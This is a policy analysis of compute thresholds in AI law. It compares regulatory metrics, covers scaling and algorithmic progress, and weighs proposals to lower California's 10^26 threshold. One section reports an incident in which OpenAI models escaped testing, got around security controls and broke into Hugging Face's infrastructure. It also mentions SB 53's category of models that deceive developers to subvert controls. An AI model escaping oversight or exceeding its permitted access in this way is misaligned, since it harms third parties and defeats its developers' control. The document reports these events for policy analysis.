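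Business users are easy to count when a service requires an account, but harder to count for other models. Suppose a developer supplies its model to 200 software companies, each with 500 business customers. The developer has 200 registered business users, but another 100,000 businesses depend on the model through those companies. Annex XIII doesn't specify whether those customers count. People who download a model and run it on their own computers may not register with anyone.

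The main problem with user numbers is that a developer may not know them until after a model is released. A developer that puts a new model into an app with 200 million users can predict its reach fairly well, but a start-up can only guess. The EU can wait until an online platform is popular before imposing extra duties, because the owner still controls the platform. A developer can't recall downloaded copies of a model. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the same objection, and argues that user numbers and spending track a model's performance less closely than training compute does, though it offers no data for that comparison.

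### How the metrics compare

The table scores each metric on the four criteria and on how closely it follows risk. A metric's definition determines whether it is quantifiable, and the timing scores mostly depend on when developers make decisions or collect data. The scores for measurability, external verification and closeness to risk are all judgements.

Some of these scores differ from Heim and Koessler's first-pass ranking. They rate training compute high for external verification, but it scores medium here because outsiders can make only rough estimates without the developer's logs. They rate training data medium to high, but it scores low here because developers rarely let outsiders see the data. Their ranking doesn't include training cost, revenue or research spending as separate metrics.

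| Metric | Quantifiable | Measurable | Knowable before deployment | Externally verifiable | Closeness to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes: a count of operations | High: results nearly agree if the rule is detailed | High: developers budget for it, though post-training can overrun | Medium: auditors need logs | Medium: rises with capability but misses distillation |
| Effective compute | Yes: operations times a multiplier | Low: the multiplier depends on the reference method | Medium: small experiments give an early estimate | Low: training methods are secret | Medium: allows for better algorithms, but poorly for post-training |
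| Inference compute | Yes: a count of operations | Medium: providers can log it, but private users may not | Low: depends on later use | Medium: cloud records help | Low: mainly shows popularity |
| Capability evaluations | Yes: a test score | Medium: testers must use the same set-up | Medium: possible before release but not before training | Medium: outsiders need access to the model | High: they test the ability itself, though a low score proves little |
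| Composite capability index | Yes: one score from many tests | Medium: new results can change old scores | Medium: needs a trained model | Medium: outsiders can repeat only the public tests | Medium: an overall score can hide a specific danger |
| Risk estimates | Yes: a probability of a stated harm | Low: experts can differ many times over | Medium: possible, but needs guesses about use | Low: there is no record to check against | High: they concern harm directly, if the estimates are sound |
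| Parameters | Yes: a count | High: exact once the rule specifies total or active | High: set before training | Medium: easy for open models only | Low: ignores training data |
| Dataset size | Yes: a count of tokens | Medium: depends on how software splits text | High: planned before training | Low: outsiders rarely see the data | Low: ignores quality and model size |
| Data quality | No: there is no agreed scale | Low: assessors value different things | Medium: developers can inspect data early, but only by judgement | Low: the data are secret and there is no standard | Medium: shapes what a model learns |
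| Training cost | Yes: an amount of money | Medium: depends on the price and chip speed | High: developers budget for it | Medium: owned chips have no rental bill | Medium: follows compute, but less well as prices fall |
| Company revenue | Yes: an amount of money | High: standard accounting | High: uses last year's figure | High: auditors already check it | Low: reveals little about any one model |
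| Research spending | Yes: an amount of money | Medium: companies must separate research from other costs | High: uses past spending or a budget | Medium: totals are easier to audit than the split | Low: shows what a company could build, not what it built |
| Number of users | Yes: a count | Medium: resellers and downloads blur it | Low: usually a forecast until release | Medium: account records help, but downloads may leave none | Mixed: high for widespread faults, low for theft before release |

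## Does an easily measured number pick out the right models?

Training compute does well on the measurement criteria but only moderately on closeness to risk. A law that relies on it will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. How often it makes these errors depends on how closely compute is linked to loss, loss to capability, and capability to harm. All three links are loose, and evidence from 2026 suggests that the first two are looser than many people assumed when they wrote the current laws.

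### From operations to harm

Scaling laws, which connect compute to loss, often take this form:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is training compute. E is a floor that no amount of training gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 11 per cent. The constants hold only for one training method and one kind of data, so a developer that improves the method or the data gets a different curve.

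In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed loss figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Extra compute alone probably can't explain the change. Suppose that loss falls by the same amount each time compute doubles, and that OpenAI's pre-training compute had been growing fourfold a year, like the industry's. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, compute would have to grow by a factor of 4^7.1, or about 19,000, every year. Most of the change must then have come from better methods or better data.

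gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used a backlog of new chips all at once. If OpenAI's pre-training compute had been growing by only 30 per cent a year before the change, then by the same calculation it would have had to grow about 6.4 times a year afterwards, which is large but possible. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that it is the default explanation and others need to improve on it. On either account, the loss that a model reaches with a given number of operations can change a lot within a year.

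The connection between loss and capability is weaker still because pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

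The table gives some of the figures from Anthropic's reply, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them. The losses of the two companies' models aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
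| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The frontier has recently taken about a year to advance that far on Epoch AI's similar scale. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points lower than o3. Longer reasoning at answer time accounts for some of these gaps.

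A threshold based on cumulative training compute avoids part of this problem because it counts reinforcement learning, but it still gives every operation the same weight. In oaoage's summary, Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the loss figure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. A compute threshold that counted only pre-training would create the same incentive.

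Loss can also improve suddenly without a matching jump in capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model with much better pre-training may gain less from long reasoning than an older model that uses extra tokens well. METR published this hypothesis in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

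The harm a model causes depends on the people who use it and the people who defend against it, as well as on its capability. Heim and Koessler list the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society can withstand an attack. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders use it to repair their systems, although its training compute and test scores stay the same. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary of the California expert group's report by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, contrasts a smaller model that helps design malware, which would deserve scrutiny, with a larger one that a business uses only to analyse its data, which might not.

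The weaknesses of the three connections compound. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, and the true figures are unknown and surely differ from one danger to another. Compute is more useful for comparing models when they differ greatly in how much they used. A model trained with 10^26 operations is very likely to be more capable than one from the same year trained with 10^22. But if one model used 8 × 10^25 operations and another used 1.2 × 10^26, compute is a poor guide to which is more dangerous, even though a threshold at 10^26 would put them on opposite sides.

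### Hooker's objection and the reply

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made an early case against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that these are real difficulties, but argue that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold and misdescribes the laws that already use one.

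Heim and Koessler want a threshold only to identify models that somebody should look at more closely. They accept that some high-compute models will turn out to be of little concern and that some low-compute models could present significant risks, though they say other laws partly deal with those risks. Hooker's objection would be close to decisive if crossing the threshold were instead taken to mean that a model was dangerous.

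This reply works much better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The next stage of scrutiny can clear a harmless model that the filter selects, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches that stage. Whether compute is good enough as an initial filter therefore depends mostly on how many dangerous models it misses and how much burden a lower threshold would add.

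Suppose that developers train 40 models in a year with more than 10^25 operations each, and that 10 of these are above 10^26. Eight of the 40 have a dangerous ability, including five of the 10 above 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 covers five dangerous models and five harmless ones, while a threshold of 10^25 covers all eight dangerous models and 32 harmless ones.

If the law requires only tests costing $200,000 per model, the lower threshold costs an extra $6 million and finds three additional dangerous models, which seems worth the money. If it requires $10 million of security measures per model, the extra cost is $300 million, and $270 million of that goes to securing models that didn't need it. A legislator therefore can't tell which threshold is better from the number of operations alone.

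Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary measures above a compute threshold, provided that developers can drop any that prove unnecessary on closer study. This would reduce the burden on developers of harmless models, but it would not address dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Hooker's warning about obsolescence depends on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. Estimates of its speed differ greatly. Epoch AI's interval for pre-training, again read as doubling times, is already wide. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the improvement at roughly 16- to 60-fold per year.

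The MIRI estimate combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, it fits a line over time to the compute of models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by about 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 58.

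The table shows, for each rate, how long it would take before a model trained with 10^25 operations could have an ability that first required 10^26.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed each year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slow end | 1.8 times | About 4 years |
| Epoch AI, fast end | 6.3 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, slow end | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, fast end | 60 times | 7 months |

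A legislature that revisits its threshold every few years would do reasonably well if the slowest estimate is right, but if the fastest is right, the 10^26 threshold would be out of date before most bills could become law.

The MIRI figure may overstate the rate of progress. If the first developer to reach a given level of capability made up for poor methods with an enormous number of chips, the next competent developer will seem to have made a huge advance. Distilled models may also inflate the rate, since a student model's own compute leaves out most of the compute that went into its teacher. The estimate is still relevant to a regulator, because a threshold's usefulness depends on how soon somebody below it can match a model above it, whether by using a better algorithm, learning from a good teacher model or avoiding an earlier developer's waste.

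All such estimates are based on limited data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain results by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

Algorithmic progress also doesn't help all developers equally. The *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which introduces research by MIT FutureTech, reports that most of the innovations tested gave the same small improvement at any scale, and that together these came to less than a tenfold gain. It attributes most of the past decade's improvement in pre-training to a few innovations that help more as compute increases. A developer using 10^26 operations could gain a great deal from them, while one using 10^23 gains little. If that is right, a threshold near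 the frontier goes out of date quickly, but very small models are catching up more slowly than the headline rates imply.

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a threshold over time, but Heim and Koessler give several reasons to raise it. Regulators may learn that models just above the threshold are harmless. Cheaper chips and better methods bring smaller companies into scope, raising the burden of the law and the cost of oversight. Society may also adapt to the risks. The choice depends partly on the law's purpose. If legislators fear a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If they mainly want early warning of abilities that no model has had before, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Current laws aren't clearly designed for one purpose or the other.

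### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that many of its models did not exceed the American threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another LessWrong thread, quotes the company's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP and in many cases "considerably less". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified on social media that the figure includes post-training. In the same thread, forum member Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish was referring to most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities".

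SB 53 doesn't count a model trained with less than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish a transparency report before releasing one. Grok 3's training compute is above the threshold, although the best models of 2026 are far more capable. This is close to the error Hooker predicted, with an older, weaker model above the threshold and newer, stronger ones below it.

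The law still applies to Anthropic if it has trained at least one model above 10^26. Nesov notes that the statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than that, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. In that case Anthropic would need a safety framework and would have to report on its largest models but not on the others. That may be tolerable when one company makes both kinds of model, but these requirements wouldn't apply to a rival that reached the same capability without training any model above 10^26.

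Anthropic's statement is also vague in ways that matter to a legislator. "Considerably less" than 10^26 might mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24, and only the first is above the EU threshold. The total might also change under another counting rule. The European Commission, for example, would include operations used to generate private synthetic data, and McCandlish's clarification, as the thread reports it, concerns post-training.

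Outside estimates had been much higher. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of those models were below 10^26. The earlier estimate was at least three times too high for those models and wrongly placed them above the American threshold.

backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, since it suggests that dangerous models may soon need less compute than such monitoring can detect. Nesov is less pessimistic. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10^26 to match it. On those assumptions, which Nesov offers as guesses, the threshold would be roughly right for a model like Fable today and too high by the time methods improved again.

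### Why the Hugging Face intrusion escaped SB 53

The best-known failure of SB 53, in the case of two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, may have had little to do with compute. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek described hundreds of AI agents that coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. The state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

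"Threshold" could refer to either of two conditions in the law. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which has to involve a frontier model, and so depends on the 10^26 test, and also has to be serious enough. The state's reported wording doesn't settle which condition the intrusion failed, but under the text of the law, the seriousness test is enough on its own to explain why it didn't qualify.

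SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident include the theft or alteration of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a danger of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The definition in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but the evasion must threaten harm on that scale, and a hack that exposes data and compromises servers falls well short of it.

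The remaining category comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models had escaped from testing, so lawyers could argue about both conditions.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations wouldn't by itself have made the intrusion reportable. Even if both models had been trained with 10^27 operations, the intrusion would have had to fit one of those four descriptions. A broader definition of an incident would have made it reportable only if the models were above the compute threshold. The case is therefore better evidence that SB 53 defines harm too narrowly than that it measures models badly.

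OpenAI drew a similar practical conclusion. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The state issued its own recommendations in November. A press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and proposes expanding incident reporting.

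### Should the threshold fall to 10^25?

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of two bills introduced on 7 December, describes California's AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53, with evaluators embedded in the companies, real enforcement and a training compute threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26. Mowshowitz, a long-standing critic of weak AI laws, strongly supports the bill.

Anthropic's figures are the best argument for lowering the threshold to 10^25. A law meant for the most capable models shouldn't miss many of the models that advance the frontier, and SB 53, with its threshold of 10^26, apparently does. At 10^25, a model would fall outside the law only if its training used less than a tenth of Anthropic's stated upper figure. The change would also match the EU's threshold, so a developer that sells in both places could plan around one number, although the two laws would still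 differ on what to count.

The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would burden smaller developers. Renting chips for 10^25 operations costs roughly $7 million to $13 million, depending on the assumed chip speed. A well-funded start-up can afford either amount. If every developer's compute grows fourfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold extends the law to developers about 20 months behind the leaders.

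The objection is stronger as a forecast than as a description of who would be covered now. So far, the smaller projects with detailed public records remain below even 10^25 operations, and Thomson Reuters' own training and Ai2's Olmo 3.1 were both well short of it. Olmo 3.1 would have taken about 1.9 × 10^24 operations at 40 per cent utilisation. A project of that size would pass 10^25 in a little over a year if its compute grew fourfold annually.

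How much the objection matters depends on the duties. Sending the state a compute estimate and a set of test results would ruin few start-ups, but hosting a permanent team of outside evaluators could ruin more of them. SB 53 already reserves its costlier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Mowshowitz says that the meaningful restrictions in the new bills fall only on the leading laboratories. A low compute threshold combined with a separate test for expensive duties would address most of the concern about small companies.

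Neither side knows with much confidence how many models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish their totals, and Nesov's estimate and Anthropic's disclosure differ by about half the distance between the two thresholds on a logarithmic scale. A state could settle this with fairly little effort by asking every developer that has used more than, say, 10^24 operations to train a model for a confidential total before deciding where the heavier duties should begin.

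A lower threshold would also miss some models. The distilled student in the earlier example took 3 × 10^24 operations, so it would not be covered even if the threshold were cut from 10^26 to 10^25. Cutting the threshold further to include a few unusual models like this one would also bring in many ordinary ones.

### Ways for a law to correct the number

Legislators can keep a simple compute threshold and add a way to correct its mistakes, but each way of doing so makes the law less predictable for developers or gives the regulator less warning. The ratings in the table are judgements.

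| Method | Mistake it corrects | Cost in certainty | Cost in advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption that a developer can rebut (EU) | Covering a harmless model | Low: the developer is covered unless the Commission agrees otherwise | None |
| Designation of models below the threshold (EU) | Missing a dangerous model | High: the criteria have no fixed weights | High: the regulator needs evidence about the model |
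| Annual review (SB 53) | Either, after a delay | Low: only the legislature can change the number | Low: developers can see a change coming |
| Threshold that moves with the frontier | A number that has become too low or too high | Medium: it depends on other companies' models | Medium: it may change after a developer has made its plans |
| Compute first, then evaluation | Heavy duties for a harmless model | Medium: a developer learns its full duties only after testing | High for the heavy duties, none for the light ones |
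| Company spending combined with compute (SB 27) | Covering a small developer | Medium: companies must classify their spending | Medium: it looks back over 12 months |

A developer that disputes the EU's presumption of systemic risk makes its case when it notifies the Commission, so the Commission hears about the model either way. The developer also carries the burden of proof, which is sensible because it knows the most about the model and has a reason to produce the evidence.

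The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. That power fills the gap in Heim and Koessler's reply to Hooker, because it gives somebody the job of looking for dangerous models that the filter missed. A model distilled from a more capable one, with the same abilities, would be an obvious candidate. But a developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations can't calculate in advance whether the Commission will designate it, and the Commission probably won't know enough to decide until people are using the model. Its evaluation unit is too small to examine every minor model in Europe.

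The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. California gives its regulators no such power. The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, according to the State of California's list of required reports, but it can only recommend changes, and the legislature can ignore them.

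California legislators considered a faster procedure and rejected it. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust definitions by regulation, a power that the vetoed SB 1047 also gave to officials. An Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of that power from SB 53 among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. The same amendments excluded models below the compute threshold.

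The slower procedure protects developers from sudden changes by an official, but it also gives the figure time to become outdated. If the department recommends a new figure in January 2027 and a bill takes effect a year later, the estimates above imply that the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen by a factor of 1.8 to 60 in the meantime. A legislature could compensate by choosing a figure somewhat lower than the one it thinks is right today.

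A threshold that moves automatically would avoid the wait. For example, a law could cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The number of covered models would stay small however fast the industry grew, but a developer couldn't tell whether its model was covered without knowing a competitor's secret compute total. The regulator could restore most of the certainty by publishing a figure each January and keeping it fixed for the year.

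A more serious problem is that this threshold would rise even as better training methods reduce the compute needed to produce a given dangerous ability. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold rises 16-fold in two years. If training methods also become 6.3 times as efficient each year, a model just under the new threshold would be equivalent to one trained by the old methods with about 640 times the compute of the old threshold. The new model might easily have an ability that was alarming two years earlier. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone else with a single wasteful run.

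The regulator could instead tie the compute threshold to capability. Each year it would find the least compute any developer had used to reach a chosen capability score, and set the threshold at or somewhat below that amount. The threshold would then fall as algorithms improved. But this approach would also have the problems of capability scores, and developers planning a long training run would have to guess the next year's threshold.

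For their two-stage approach, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with evaluations to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. Neither evaluations nor user numbers can be used until a model exists, so a law could impose temporary security duties during training, like those Heim and Koessler would allow above a compute threshold.

SB 27, the other California bill of 7 December, combines a compute threshold with a spending threshold. It would apply to a developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from 1 April 2027 such a company could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research. It also couldn't use a model to automate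 its research until a set period had passed since it last changed the model's parameters. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the period.

These are far heavier duties than Heim and Koessler would attach to a compute threshold. But the spending test mostly determines who is covered, and because the duties concern how a company runs its research, a test of the company suits them better than a test of the model. The spending requirement also exempts a start-up that trains one model with 2 × 10^25 operations. However, it gives the regulator less notice of a new competitor, because a company could spend heavily for most of a year before reaching $1 billion.

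Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they think its compute threshold could make much of it ineffective. Both restrictions apply only to models above 10^25 operations, so a company could do its automated research with smaller models. Methods are improving so fast that a newly trained model below the threshold may outperform the older, larger ones that the waiting period would allow. As they read the bill, even the $1 billion spending threshold covers only research on models above 10^25 operations. If a company spent $1.4 billion, including $500 million on work with models of 8 × 10^24 operations, only $900 million would count and the company would be exempt.

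They also have doubts about measurement. The bill lets each developer choose how to count operations for the cap on research compute, so a company with several types of chip could pick the method and divide the work among its chips to report the lowest research share. Independent verification of the companies' reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. If legislators removed it, the waiting period and the cap would apply to small models too, and companies would gain much less by keeping a model's training compute under a particular number.
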